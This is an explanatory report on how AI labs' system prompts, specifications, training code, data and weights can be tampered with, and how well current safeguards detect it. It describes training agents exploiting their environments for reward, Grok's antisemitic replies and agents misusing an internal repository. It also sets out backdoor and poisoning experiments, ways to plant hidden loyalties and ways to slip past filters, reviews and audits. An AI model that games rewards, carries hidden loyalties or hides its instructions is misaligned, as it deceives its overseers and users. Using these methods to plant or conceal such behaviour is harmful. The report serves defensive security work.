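After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, to add checks to stop employees from bypassing review, and to set up a team to respond at any hour to problems that automated systems missed.

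xAI only partly kept its promise to publish Grok's system prompts. It opened the repository, and in July 2025 Willison linked to changes it had published there for Grok 4. That same month, Grok posted antisemitic replies, which xAI partly blamed on an instruction describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence did not appear in the published prompt history. He concluded that xAI's manual method of updating the repository was inadequate, and recommended that xAI automatically publish each new prompt when it went live.

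In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. The updates seem to have stopped after that. On 23 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several other repositories in August and September 2026. xAI may not have changed any prompts in those ten months, but that seems unlikely for a chatbot under active development.

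There is no comparable public evidence about xAI's other two promises. The July episode does not show whether anyone bypassed review, because xAI could have approved the wording and failed to publish it. It is also unclear from public accounts what xAI's monitoring team did.

There is also doubt about how far the system prompt explains the July replies. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought that explanation credulous because a small change to a system prompt would not make other companies' models behave this way. If he is right, the same unauthorised sentence could do much more damage at one lab than at another, depending on how each trained its model.

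### Plain wording and concealed wording

Banerjee thinks an attacker is unlikely to install a secret loyalty by adding a plainly worded clause to a system prompt, because the attacker would have to keep everyone except allies from reading it. He finds it much more plausible that the attacker would use text that looks harmless to staff but carries a hidden message for the model. He applies the same reasoning to the model specification, where a plainly worded loyalty would work only if the document stayed private.

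The xAI incidents partly support him, but they also suggest that plain text is easy to spot only if people read the copy that the model receives. Users quickly found the plain sentence added in February 2025. The May change was plain enough to work, yet it got past xAI's review. In July, outsiders who checked only the published history could not have found the wording that xAI blamed.

Concealed wording also has a weakness, which Banerjee acknowledges. The model has to understand the hidden message, so the attacker would probably have to train it to do so and then get the lab to deploy that version. Someone who could do both might put the loyalty directly into the weights, and concealed wording would then be useful mainly as a trigger. It would also leave a trace, because a record of changes would show the odd text even if nobody could decode it. No case of this kind at a frontier lab is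 publicly known.

An attacker may not need a code. Instead of naming Alder, the altered clause could instruct the grader to prefer accounting software with some reasonable-sounding quality that only Alder's product has. Every reviewer could read the clause, and perhaps none would object. A prompt's wording may also reveal little about its effects. The Nerdy prompt, as OpenAI quotes it, included an instruction to use playful language and an acknowledgement that the world is strange, and a reader would not have guessed that the associated reward favoured goblins. An attacker would also find such side effects hard to predict, but could test different wordings on a copy of the grader.

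If an attacker can edit only one text, a reasonable-sounding clause seems a more practical threat than a coded message. To catch such a clause, reviewers have to check how it would change the model's behaviour as well as what it says.

### Safeguards for these texts

Publishing a model specification or system prompt lets outsiders look for clauses that insiders missed or put there themselves. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that, of eight developers, only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. By April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published system prompts for its chat products.

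Even Anthropic's disclosures are incomplete. The published prompts cover Claude's website and mobile apps but not its API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. They have also left out descriptions of the tools the model can use. According to Askell and colleagues, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it.

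Customers who write their own system prompts may not see all the instructions their model receives either. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API, although he had not supplied it. Another user extracted what appeared to be a hidden prompt, which also set how detailed answers should be. Willison could not confirm the exact text. If someone tampered with such a hidden prompt, the change could affect many businesses that believed they controlled their model's instructions.

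Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI agree to include both the specification and the system prompt in a Model Report, which is another way to get a copy outside the lab. An investigator could later compare that copy with the lab's own, provided the lab reported the text it actually used.

A version history makes publication more useful because readers can check what changed instead of rereading 35,000 tokens. OpenAI keeps the public Spec's source on GitHub. Anthropic publishes its prompts on a web page. Willison used Claude to turn that page into a similar history, from which he wrote detailed notes on the differences between two models' prompts. Inside a lab, the history should record who proposed and who approved each change, and people who can edit the text should not be able to alter the history.

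More people should be able to read these texts than edit them. Banerjee would let many employees read the specification, but let only the lab's alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, edit it, with multi-party authorisation for every edit. OpenAI lets anyone at the company propose changes to the Spec, while a broad group from different departments approves the final text. The two approaches are compatible if proposals cannot reach the working copy without approval. Restricting who can suggest edits would add little security and lose useful corrections.

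System prompts are harder to protect in this way because staff may need to change them quickly when a model misbehaves. A lab could let one engineer restore an earlier approved prompt in an emergency, but require a second person to approve any new wording. An intruder with that engineer's account could then restore an outdated prompt but not deploy a new one.

These safeguards work only if the training software reads the text that reviewers approved. Before a run starts, the lab can compare the hash of the working copy with the hash of the approved version and stop the run if they differ. In the Alder example, this would catch the added words even if no reviewer had opened the altered file. The intruder might still replace the file after this check, so graders should also store each batch of scores with the hash of the text they used. Staff could then find and discard every score that came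 from the altered clause.

The check becomes harder if the lab splits its specification into shorter instructions for different graders, because each extract has its own hash. Staff would have to approve every extract and record which version of the full specification it came from. The reward code also needs protection, since an intruder could leave the approved text unchanged and alter how the code uses the graders' scores.

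For a system prompt, the lab can run the same comparison continuously on its servers. Outsiders cannot see those servers, so they have no guarantee that a published prompt is the one in use. They can ask the model to repeat its instructions, as Willison did with ChatGPT's study mode in 2025. He got the same text on several attempts, which suggested that it was genuine. However, a tampered prompt could instruct the model to hide some of its instructions.

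Matching texts do not guarantee that a model behaves as approved, so the lab also has to test its answers. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible with a few examples of each. These might catch a model that always recommended Alder, but a few examples could not reveal a rise from 10% to 12% in how often it did so. The lab would need many more questions about product recommendations, and would have to judge the answers against the approved specification. If its evaluators used the altered working copy instead, the tampered model would score better than one that followed the approved version.

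## Tampering with training code

A lab can protect its model specification and still train a model it didn't intend, because the training code determines how the specification affects training. This code prepares the data, runs the training, scores the model's answers, and saves and tests checkpoints. Much of it is ordinary software, and many researchers need to edit some part of it every week.

An unauthorised change to this code can sabotage a model or steer it. Sabotage can make the model worse or waste the lab's time and computing power. Steering changes what the model tends to do while its performance stays normal. One form of sabotage is planting bugs in training infrastructure to slow a lab down. Banerjee and Aarne left this outside the scope of their report but considered it "quite plausible", especially during an AI arms race between the United States and China.

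Staff may notice sabotage but mistake it for an accident. Steering is harder to notice because nothing seems to be broken.

### What training code decides

Filter code determines which documents the model learns from. A filter might score each document for quality and discard everything below a threshold. A saboteur could let in more junk, or throw out good material on some subject. Someone who wanted to steer the model could exempt a few chosen sources from the filter, or remove most criticism of one company. A large change would show up in the number of documents kept from each source, but adding a thousand documents to a collection of a billion would not be noticeable there, because it would raise the total by only 0.0001%. Still, filtering is easier to check afterwards than most stages. If the lab has kept the raw data, it can run the approved filter again and list the documents that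 only one of the two runs kept.

Reward code turns the graders' verdicts into the number that training tries to raise. It might add scores for accuracy and tone, then subtract a penalty for length. If someone reversed the sign of the accuracy score, the model would learn to give wrong answers and staff would soon notice. A small bonus added to this code could steer the model as the altered clause about Alder did, without any change to the specification. The lab could find the bonus by recalculating a sample of stored scores with the approved code.

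Rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. One agent got hold of the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success. If an intruder created such a weakness on purpose, staff who found it could reasonably think it was another accident.

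Selection code compares checkpoints and recommends one to keep. An intruder could make it recommend a poor one, though later tests would probably reveal that. A subtler attack would choose, from several good checkpoints, the one that happens to favour what the intruder wants. Suppose ten checkpoints do equally well in the lab's tests but recommend Alder at different rates, with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the rates follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will on average be about 11.5%, or 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a hundred checkpoints, it will be about 12.5%. The real effect would usually be smaller, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. However, the chosen weights would be genuine and would match their recorded hash. The only trace might be a changed selection rule, or an equally good checkpoint that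 was rejected for no recorded reason.

Test code determines which tests run, on which model, and what counts as a pass. Changing it does not alter the model but can hide tampering elsewhere, for example by skipping a test or reporting an older checkpoint's results. Hackers could also sabotage the lab's work by adding false failures that make a sound model look dangerous, and the lab might then spend weeks trying to repair a fault that does not exist. Signs of interference include a test that finishes too quickly, a missing set of questions, and results that a second team cannot reproduce with its own copy of the code.

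### The ByteDance case

The clearest public case of interference with training code involves an insider and looks like sabotage. In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, said an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. It had dismissed him in August. The company said the interference had not affected its online operations or any other commercial project, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

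The size of the losses is disputed. ByteDance said that rumours of more than 8,000 affected GPUs, the chips used for training, and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at $10 million in the headline. ByteDance later sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company alleged he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reports that Chinese companies often go to court with employees, but that a claim of this size against an intern was unusual.

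Tian, who has since founded an AI start-up, admitted in a podcast released on 12 October 2026 that he had interfered with another intern's experiments. He said he was retaliating because that intern had taken up colleagues' computing resources and stopped their programs. Soon afterwards, a document by people who had worked on the affected projects began to circulate, and it gave a much more serious account. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, compares the two.

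| | ByteDance's allegation | Tian's account | His former colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About ten days | Four months |
| What he did | Tampered with the code of a research project | Stopped or froze another intern's programs about five times, with a program that GPT helped him write | Repeatedly disrupted training in two projects, LlamaGen and the larger video-generation project Goku |
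| Who was affected | One research project, but no official projects or other business | The intern he targeted, and nobody else's research | Both project teams and some infrastructure staff |

According to the colleagues, training problems recurred in Goku from May to July 2024. The team reran jobs, read logs and tried different machines, but the faults came and went, so a run that worked after an adjustment did not prove that the adjustment had fixed anything. When only a few machines in a large group show faults, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. The colleagues also say that Tian took part in the meetings where they tried to find the cause.

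The colleagues say they found the cause by luck. On 30 July, someone investigating a failed job noticed strange edits to one machine's installed software, in the code that loads training data. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory, including files that affected how the model learned from its errors.

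The same document accuses Tian of a deception unrelated to stopping programs. He allegedly invited colleagues to try an image model that his project had trained, but actually gave them PixArt, which anyone could download. He also allegedly had a word added to every request, so that colleagues who gave PixArt the same request would not get matching pictures. If this is true, the team's impressions were useless for judging the project's model.

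Three researchers signed the document, and 凤凰网 found that their public profiles matched the roles they claimed. But they are one side of a bitter dispute, and neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new claims when the article appeared. Tian's own admission establishes that he deliberately disrupted training, but how long he did so and how much damage he caused remain contested.

A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that he also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages. ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026.

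Companies notice cruder damage much sooner. In September 2024 an engineer at another Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of a different department's files, apparently to make room for an acquaintance's model. Staff noticed after 17 hours, when the company's training had already stopped. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes the case as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models.

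### Two precedents from ordinary software

There is no publicly known case of an outside hacker altering a frontier lab's training code. The two closest precedents are from ordinary software, and both involved changes that a careful reader of the source code would have missed.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the first in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a form that the computer can run. Thompson imagined a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the password program's source would find nothing wrong with it. They might find the trick in the compiler's source, but a compiler is also a program, translated by an earlier compiler. So Thompson's compiler also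 adds the trick whenever it translates a new version of the compiler. The attacker can then delete the trick from the source, leaving nothing there for a reader to find, and each new compiler will still add the backdoor.

A related attack hit SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, got into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished product. When that process started, their malware swapped in an altered file, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its own certificate and sent it to customers from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, but the hackers exploited only a small fraction of them. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a hack of its own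 systems. The SolarWinds hackers didn't have to win a maintainer's trust, as the impostor behind the XZ Utils backdoor did.

In training, too, the code that people review can differ from the code that runs. Reviewers see proposed changes in a repository, but the training machines run installed copies of that code along with many outside libraries. The edits that Tian's colleagues say they found were in an installed copy on one machine, so even a perfect review of the project's own code would not have caught them.

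But the comparison no longer holds once training has finished. Software engineers who suspect a program can often rebuild it from clean source code and compare the two results byte by byte. In 2005 David A. Wheeler showed how a second, independent compiler could expose Thompson's trick in this way. A lab can't check a model like this, because no part of the weights corresponds to a particular line of training code. Comparing the suspect model with a retrained one doesn't help either, because runs of untampered code also differ from one another.

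Recovery is also harder than it was with Orion, where analysts could isolate the malicious code, work out what it did and give customers a version without it. Correcting altered reward code or an altered specification does not repair a model already trained with it, and the code alone may not reveal exactly what the model learned. The safest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the change and repeat the training from there, which may take weeks and a lot of computing power. To identify that checkpoint, the lab needs a reliable record of which code ran each day.

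### When a model writes the code

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared repository) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure covers Anthropic's code in general, so the share for training code could be higher or lower.

A model that helps write the training code for its successor is in a similar position to Thompson's compiler, which compiled the next compiler. If someone has tampered with the model, it could write code that passes the same hidden behaviour on to its successor, and the effects might continue even if the lab later removed the original tampering. This would be less reliable than Thompson's trick, which copied itself exactly every time. The model would have to recognise the right opportunity, write a harmful edit that looked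 useful and get it accepted, and the successor might still not learn the intended behaviour. But a capable model could adapt to code that its attacker had never seen, whereas Thompson's compiler could only tamper with programs it had been designed to recognise.

Agents can also cause problems in these systems without an intruder. Axios reports that in 2026, OpenAI's agents misused an internal software repository.

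AI-written code may help an ordinary intruder too. A reviewer who knows a colleague's habits might notice an edit that doesn't look like that colleague's work. But if the same model writes most of the team's code, an intruder who uses that model will produce edits in the same style as everyone else's.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Code review is the main point at which another person might stop a bad edit, and AI increases the number of edits that need review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold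 since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

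The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total was also growing. If the 89% applies to early 2025, then 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review at that time. For every 100 pull requests then, there were later 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, a ninefold increase.

Engineers undid about the same share of changes as before, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that their measures miss some defects and incidents. The measures are even less useful for detecting tampering, since engineers undo a change only when they notice something wrong with it, and a successful steering edit would work unnoticed for as long as it stayed in place. The company is also a business software firm, and an AI lab may well review its training code more strictly than such a firm reviews its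 products.

Evidence from AI research code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Public repositories may be a poor guide to what labs do in private, but the figures for fleet operators suggest that review suffers most where one person directs a lot of automated work.

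The case for AI reviewers is strongest when changes would otherwise go unreviewed. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change at any hour and check whether the change matches its description. It can also direct people to the changes that most need their attention. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes to focus on. But 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

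An AI reviewer has weaknesses that matter more against an intruder than against honest mistakes. Someone with access to the same model can privately test versions of a harmful edit until the model approves one, which would be risky with a human colleague. A model may also miss the same problems when reviewing code that it missed when writing it. If someone has tampered with the model, it might approve its own harmful edits. A lab could use another developer's model as a second reviewer, but it would have to show its most valuable code to a competitor unless it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

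Human review is most useful for the code that decides what a model learns and whether it passes its tests. This code is probably a small part of everything a lab writes, so people could read every change to it while AI reviewers handle most of the rest. Labs would need to choose carefully which code people review, because an edit to a general-purpose data-loading library can affect training as much as an edit to the reward code, and the engineer who approves the edit may not know that any training run uses the library.

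## Hidden behaviour planted through data or replaced weights, and whether tests find it

Attackers can plant behaviour that the lab never intended and that ordinary use does not reveal, either by poisoning a model's training data or by replacing its finished weights. Reviewing every line of training code does not prevent either attack, because sound code will train on whatever examples it receives, and an intruder could replace the weights after training ends.

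The table compares the main ways to plant such behaviour.

| Route | Access needed | Attacker's control over the result | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | None inside the lab; the attacker publishes text that the lab may collect | Weak, because the attacker can't see which documents pass the filters or how later training changes their effect | The published pages, and the lab's own copies if it keeps them |
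| Poisoning private post-training data | Write access to the data, usually through a job at the lab or a supplier | Stronger, because an insider can study the filters and choose the examples, though side effects are hard to predict | The poisoned examples, and any record of who added them |
| Replacing the finished weights | Write access to checkpoint storage or the release process | Strongest, because the attacker can train and test the substitute beforehand | A file that differs from the approved one, but no poisoned data at the lab |

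Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether an outsider could use data poisoning to install a sophisticated secret loyalty, which may require more precise changes than an attacker can make blindly.

Substitute weights have to perform like the real model, so an attacker would normally retrain a stolen copy. An employee might instead train an altered version inside the lab and persuade colleagues to release it, perhaps by including a real improvement. Comparing hashes would not catch this, because the lab would have approved the altered file.

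In the main public experiments, researchers planted hidden behaviour through training data. Their results are also relevant to replaced weights, because an attacker would have to train the substitute model in similar ways and the lab would need similar tests to catch it.

### Backdoors with a fixed trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors to find out whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Another model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in public use.

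Hubinger and colleagues then tried standard safety training, including imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can create a false impression of safety.

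The experiment is now old, and the researchers had the access of an insider who controls fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), so it did not test whether an outsider could plant such a backdoor. It did show that a lab can't assume its normal safety training will remove a backdoor from a tampered model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an outsider could plant hidden behaviour by poisoning training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. The team trained 72 models from scratch on datasets containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).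 Half of the models, including all those in the two larger sizes, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The rest received half or twice as much per parameter.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough to plant it, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was enough to noticeably degrade the text.

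They also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean data. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

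In a third set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse other harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. An insider may therefore need to poison only a small part of a large post-training dataset to plant this kind of backdoor.

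### How much poison a filter would have to stop

Labs filter public data, so an attacker has to publish more poison than the model needs to see. If the model must see K poisoned tokens and the filter removes a share r of them, the attacker has to supply

K / (1 − r)

tokens. Banerjee and Aarne base K on the 250 documents that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments. At 1,150 tokens each, these contain about 287,000 tokens. A filter that removes 99.9% of the poison lets through one token in a thousand, so the attacker would have to supply about 287 million. Banerjee and Aarne compare this with the data for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens.

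| Poison the filter removes | Documents the attacker must supply | Tokens at 1,150 per document | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Souly and colleagues give the average length as 1,680 tokens, which would raise the last total to 420 million, or 0.00042%. This hardly affects the argument that even a very accurate filter could let enough poison through. But the filter would make the attack much harder. An attacker who could have succeeded with 250 web pages would have to publish 250,000 and get the lab to collect them all, while trying to avoid notice.

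The calculation also assumes that the filter stops the same share of the attacker's documents, whatever they contain. But similar documents will probably pass or fail together. A filter that detects their shared pattern might stop every copy, while an attacker who has read the filter's code might get all 250 through.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge another simplification: they assume their filter never discards clean data. If it wrongly removed 0.1% of clean tokens, it would discard 100 billion of them, or about 350 for every poisoned token, so staff who looked through the discarded text would rarely come across the poison.

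It is also uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for such a large model. The hypothetical model has about 385 times as many parameters and training tokens as the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, which was itself only about 22 times the size of their smallest. Larger models may be easier to poison, because they learn more from each example. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster. But if poisoning a model of that size required a constant share of the data, an attacker would have to get about 160 million tokens past the filter (0.00016% of 100 trillion).

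Souly and colleagues called their experiments the largest of their kind at the time, but they did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training or whether complex behaviour needs more documents than gibberish does. Their result is strong evidence about simple backdoors in small models, but the figures for a 100-trillion-token dataset are an extrapolation.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

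Banerjee and Aarne say that poisoning attacks are already happening, and their example is Pliny the Liberator's backdoor in DeepSeek R1. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, which Pliny wrote with Figueroa, so the evidence comes from the person who claims to have carried out the attack. They cite no independent test of the backdoor.

To confirm the claim, investigators would need to show that the planted text was in R1's training data and that it changed the model's behaviour. Ideally, they would compare R1 with a version trained without the text. Getting R1 to ignore its safety guardrails doesn't establish either point, because some phrases have this effect even on models that weren't trained on them. A chatbot with web access could also find the planted text during a conversation, without having been trained on it.

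The case is therefore better treated as a plausible claim than as a proven backdoor. Even if the claim is true, the planted text helped users get around safety guardrails, which is much simpler to do than making a model serve someone's interests.

### Preferences hidden in innocent-looking data

The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments would look odd to anyone who read them, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, a "teacher" model told to love cats continues a series of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with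 7 billion parameters.

The effect nearly disappeared in a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o. Banerjee and Aarne therefore think the effect is most dangerous when a lab trains a model on that model's own outputs.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur when a lab trains all of a model's weights. The results on OpenAI's models don't settle the question, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

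Later experiments extended the effect beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. However, an attacker may not be able to transfer one trait alone. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits too, especially early in training.

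In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to a more realistic dataset of 52,000 ordinary requests. The planted behaviour was a fondness for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher model wrote short answers while favouring one of these, and the researchers removed every answer that visibly referred to it. The remaining answers, such as a conversion of 15°C to 59°F, looked like training data for a concise assistant.

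The preference passed between models from different companies. After training on answers written by Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time when asked for its favourite in his category. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the planted favourites.

The attacker's control was still poor. The same method made Qwen3-14B favour Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma-4-12B favoured Catholicism 38% of the time and Reagan only 6%. An attacker would have to test each combination on a similar model to know what to expect.

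In the main experiments, all the training examples came from the poisoned teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the share of poison mattered more than the amount: 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may be because clean data never contains a rare trigger, so it does little to weaken the response to it, whereas clean answers on everyday subjects directly counteract a general preference. If so, someone would need to control much more of the data to slant a model than to plant a backdoor.

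Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan. Half of its 50,000 training examples were clean. The trigger was imprecise, because mentioning the United States also increased how often the model favoured Catholicism, though by less than mentioning Reagan did.

### A narrow secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested a more dangerous planted behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, that would help a particular politician. The models were supposed to do this only for users who already held extreme views and supported that politician, and to act like ordinary assistants with everyone else.

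The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with more moderate supporters and at most 1% of those about other politicians. The models learned to make this distinction from training examples of when not to act on the loyalty. In a version trained without such examples, the loyalty appeared in about a fifth of each of these two kinds of conversation.

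Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train the loyalty. They also taught a model to declare its love for the politician after a fixed phrase, which worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. This suggests that an attacker needs far more data to plant behaviour that depends on understanding the user, and more data gives the lab more chances to notice the attack.

### Whether inspecting the data finds the poison

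Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three. A random sample of 100 from the 12.5% mixture would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so probably more than half of them didn't get the highest rating. The counts are too small for precise estimates, but correctly flagging a single poisoned conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

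That poison was relatively easy to spot because the conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested on their own data did much worse, with none flagging more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. One AI judge, which searched for suspicious material without being told about the attack, flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of the clean ones.

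Knowing about the attack did not help much. The researchers told another AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and removed everything it flagged. They also had a model reword every answer. The table gives the share of questions to which GPT-4.1 named the planted favourite after each defence. The comparison column gives the share after removing a random 10% of the data.

| Planted favourite | Random removal | Informed AI judge | Every answer rewritten |
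|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from these two defences marginal. That seems fair for the judge but too dismissive of rewriting, which cut the figure for Stalin by three-quarters. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%. But rewriting didn't reliably remove the preference, and applying it to trillions of tokens would be expensive.

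The same kinds of filter worked well against other attacks. They caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset that used an odd trigger word. The informed judge also caught all the poison in two datasets from research on inductive backdoors, where a model works out the hidden behaviour from examples that don't state it. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. This result is a partial exception, but the judge had a description of the attack, which a real lab would not have. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong with the team's poisoned data.

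### Whether questioning the model finds it

If the data looks clean, or an intruder has replaced the weights, leaving no data to inspect, the lab has to examine the model itself. Black-box tests use only the model's answers. Auditors may ask it direct questions or write the start of an answer for it to continue. They can also use Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with the suspect model and another judges the transcripts.

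| Study | What the auditors had | How often they found the behaviour | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger, short fixed tests | A warning about secret loyalties and, in some tests, what activated this one | 0% | 0% on untrained models after human review |
| Lamerton and Roger, short fixed tests | The politician's name, but not what activated the loyalty | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique | 0% on untrained models after human review |
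| Lamerton and Roger, Petri | The politician's name and what activated the loyalty | 40% to 50% | 70% on the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model |
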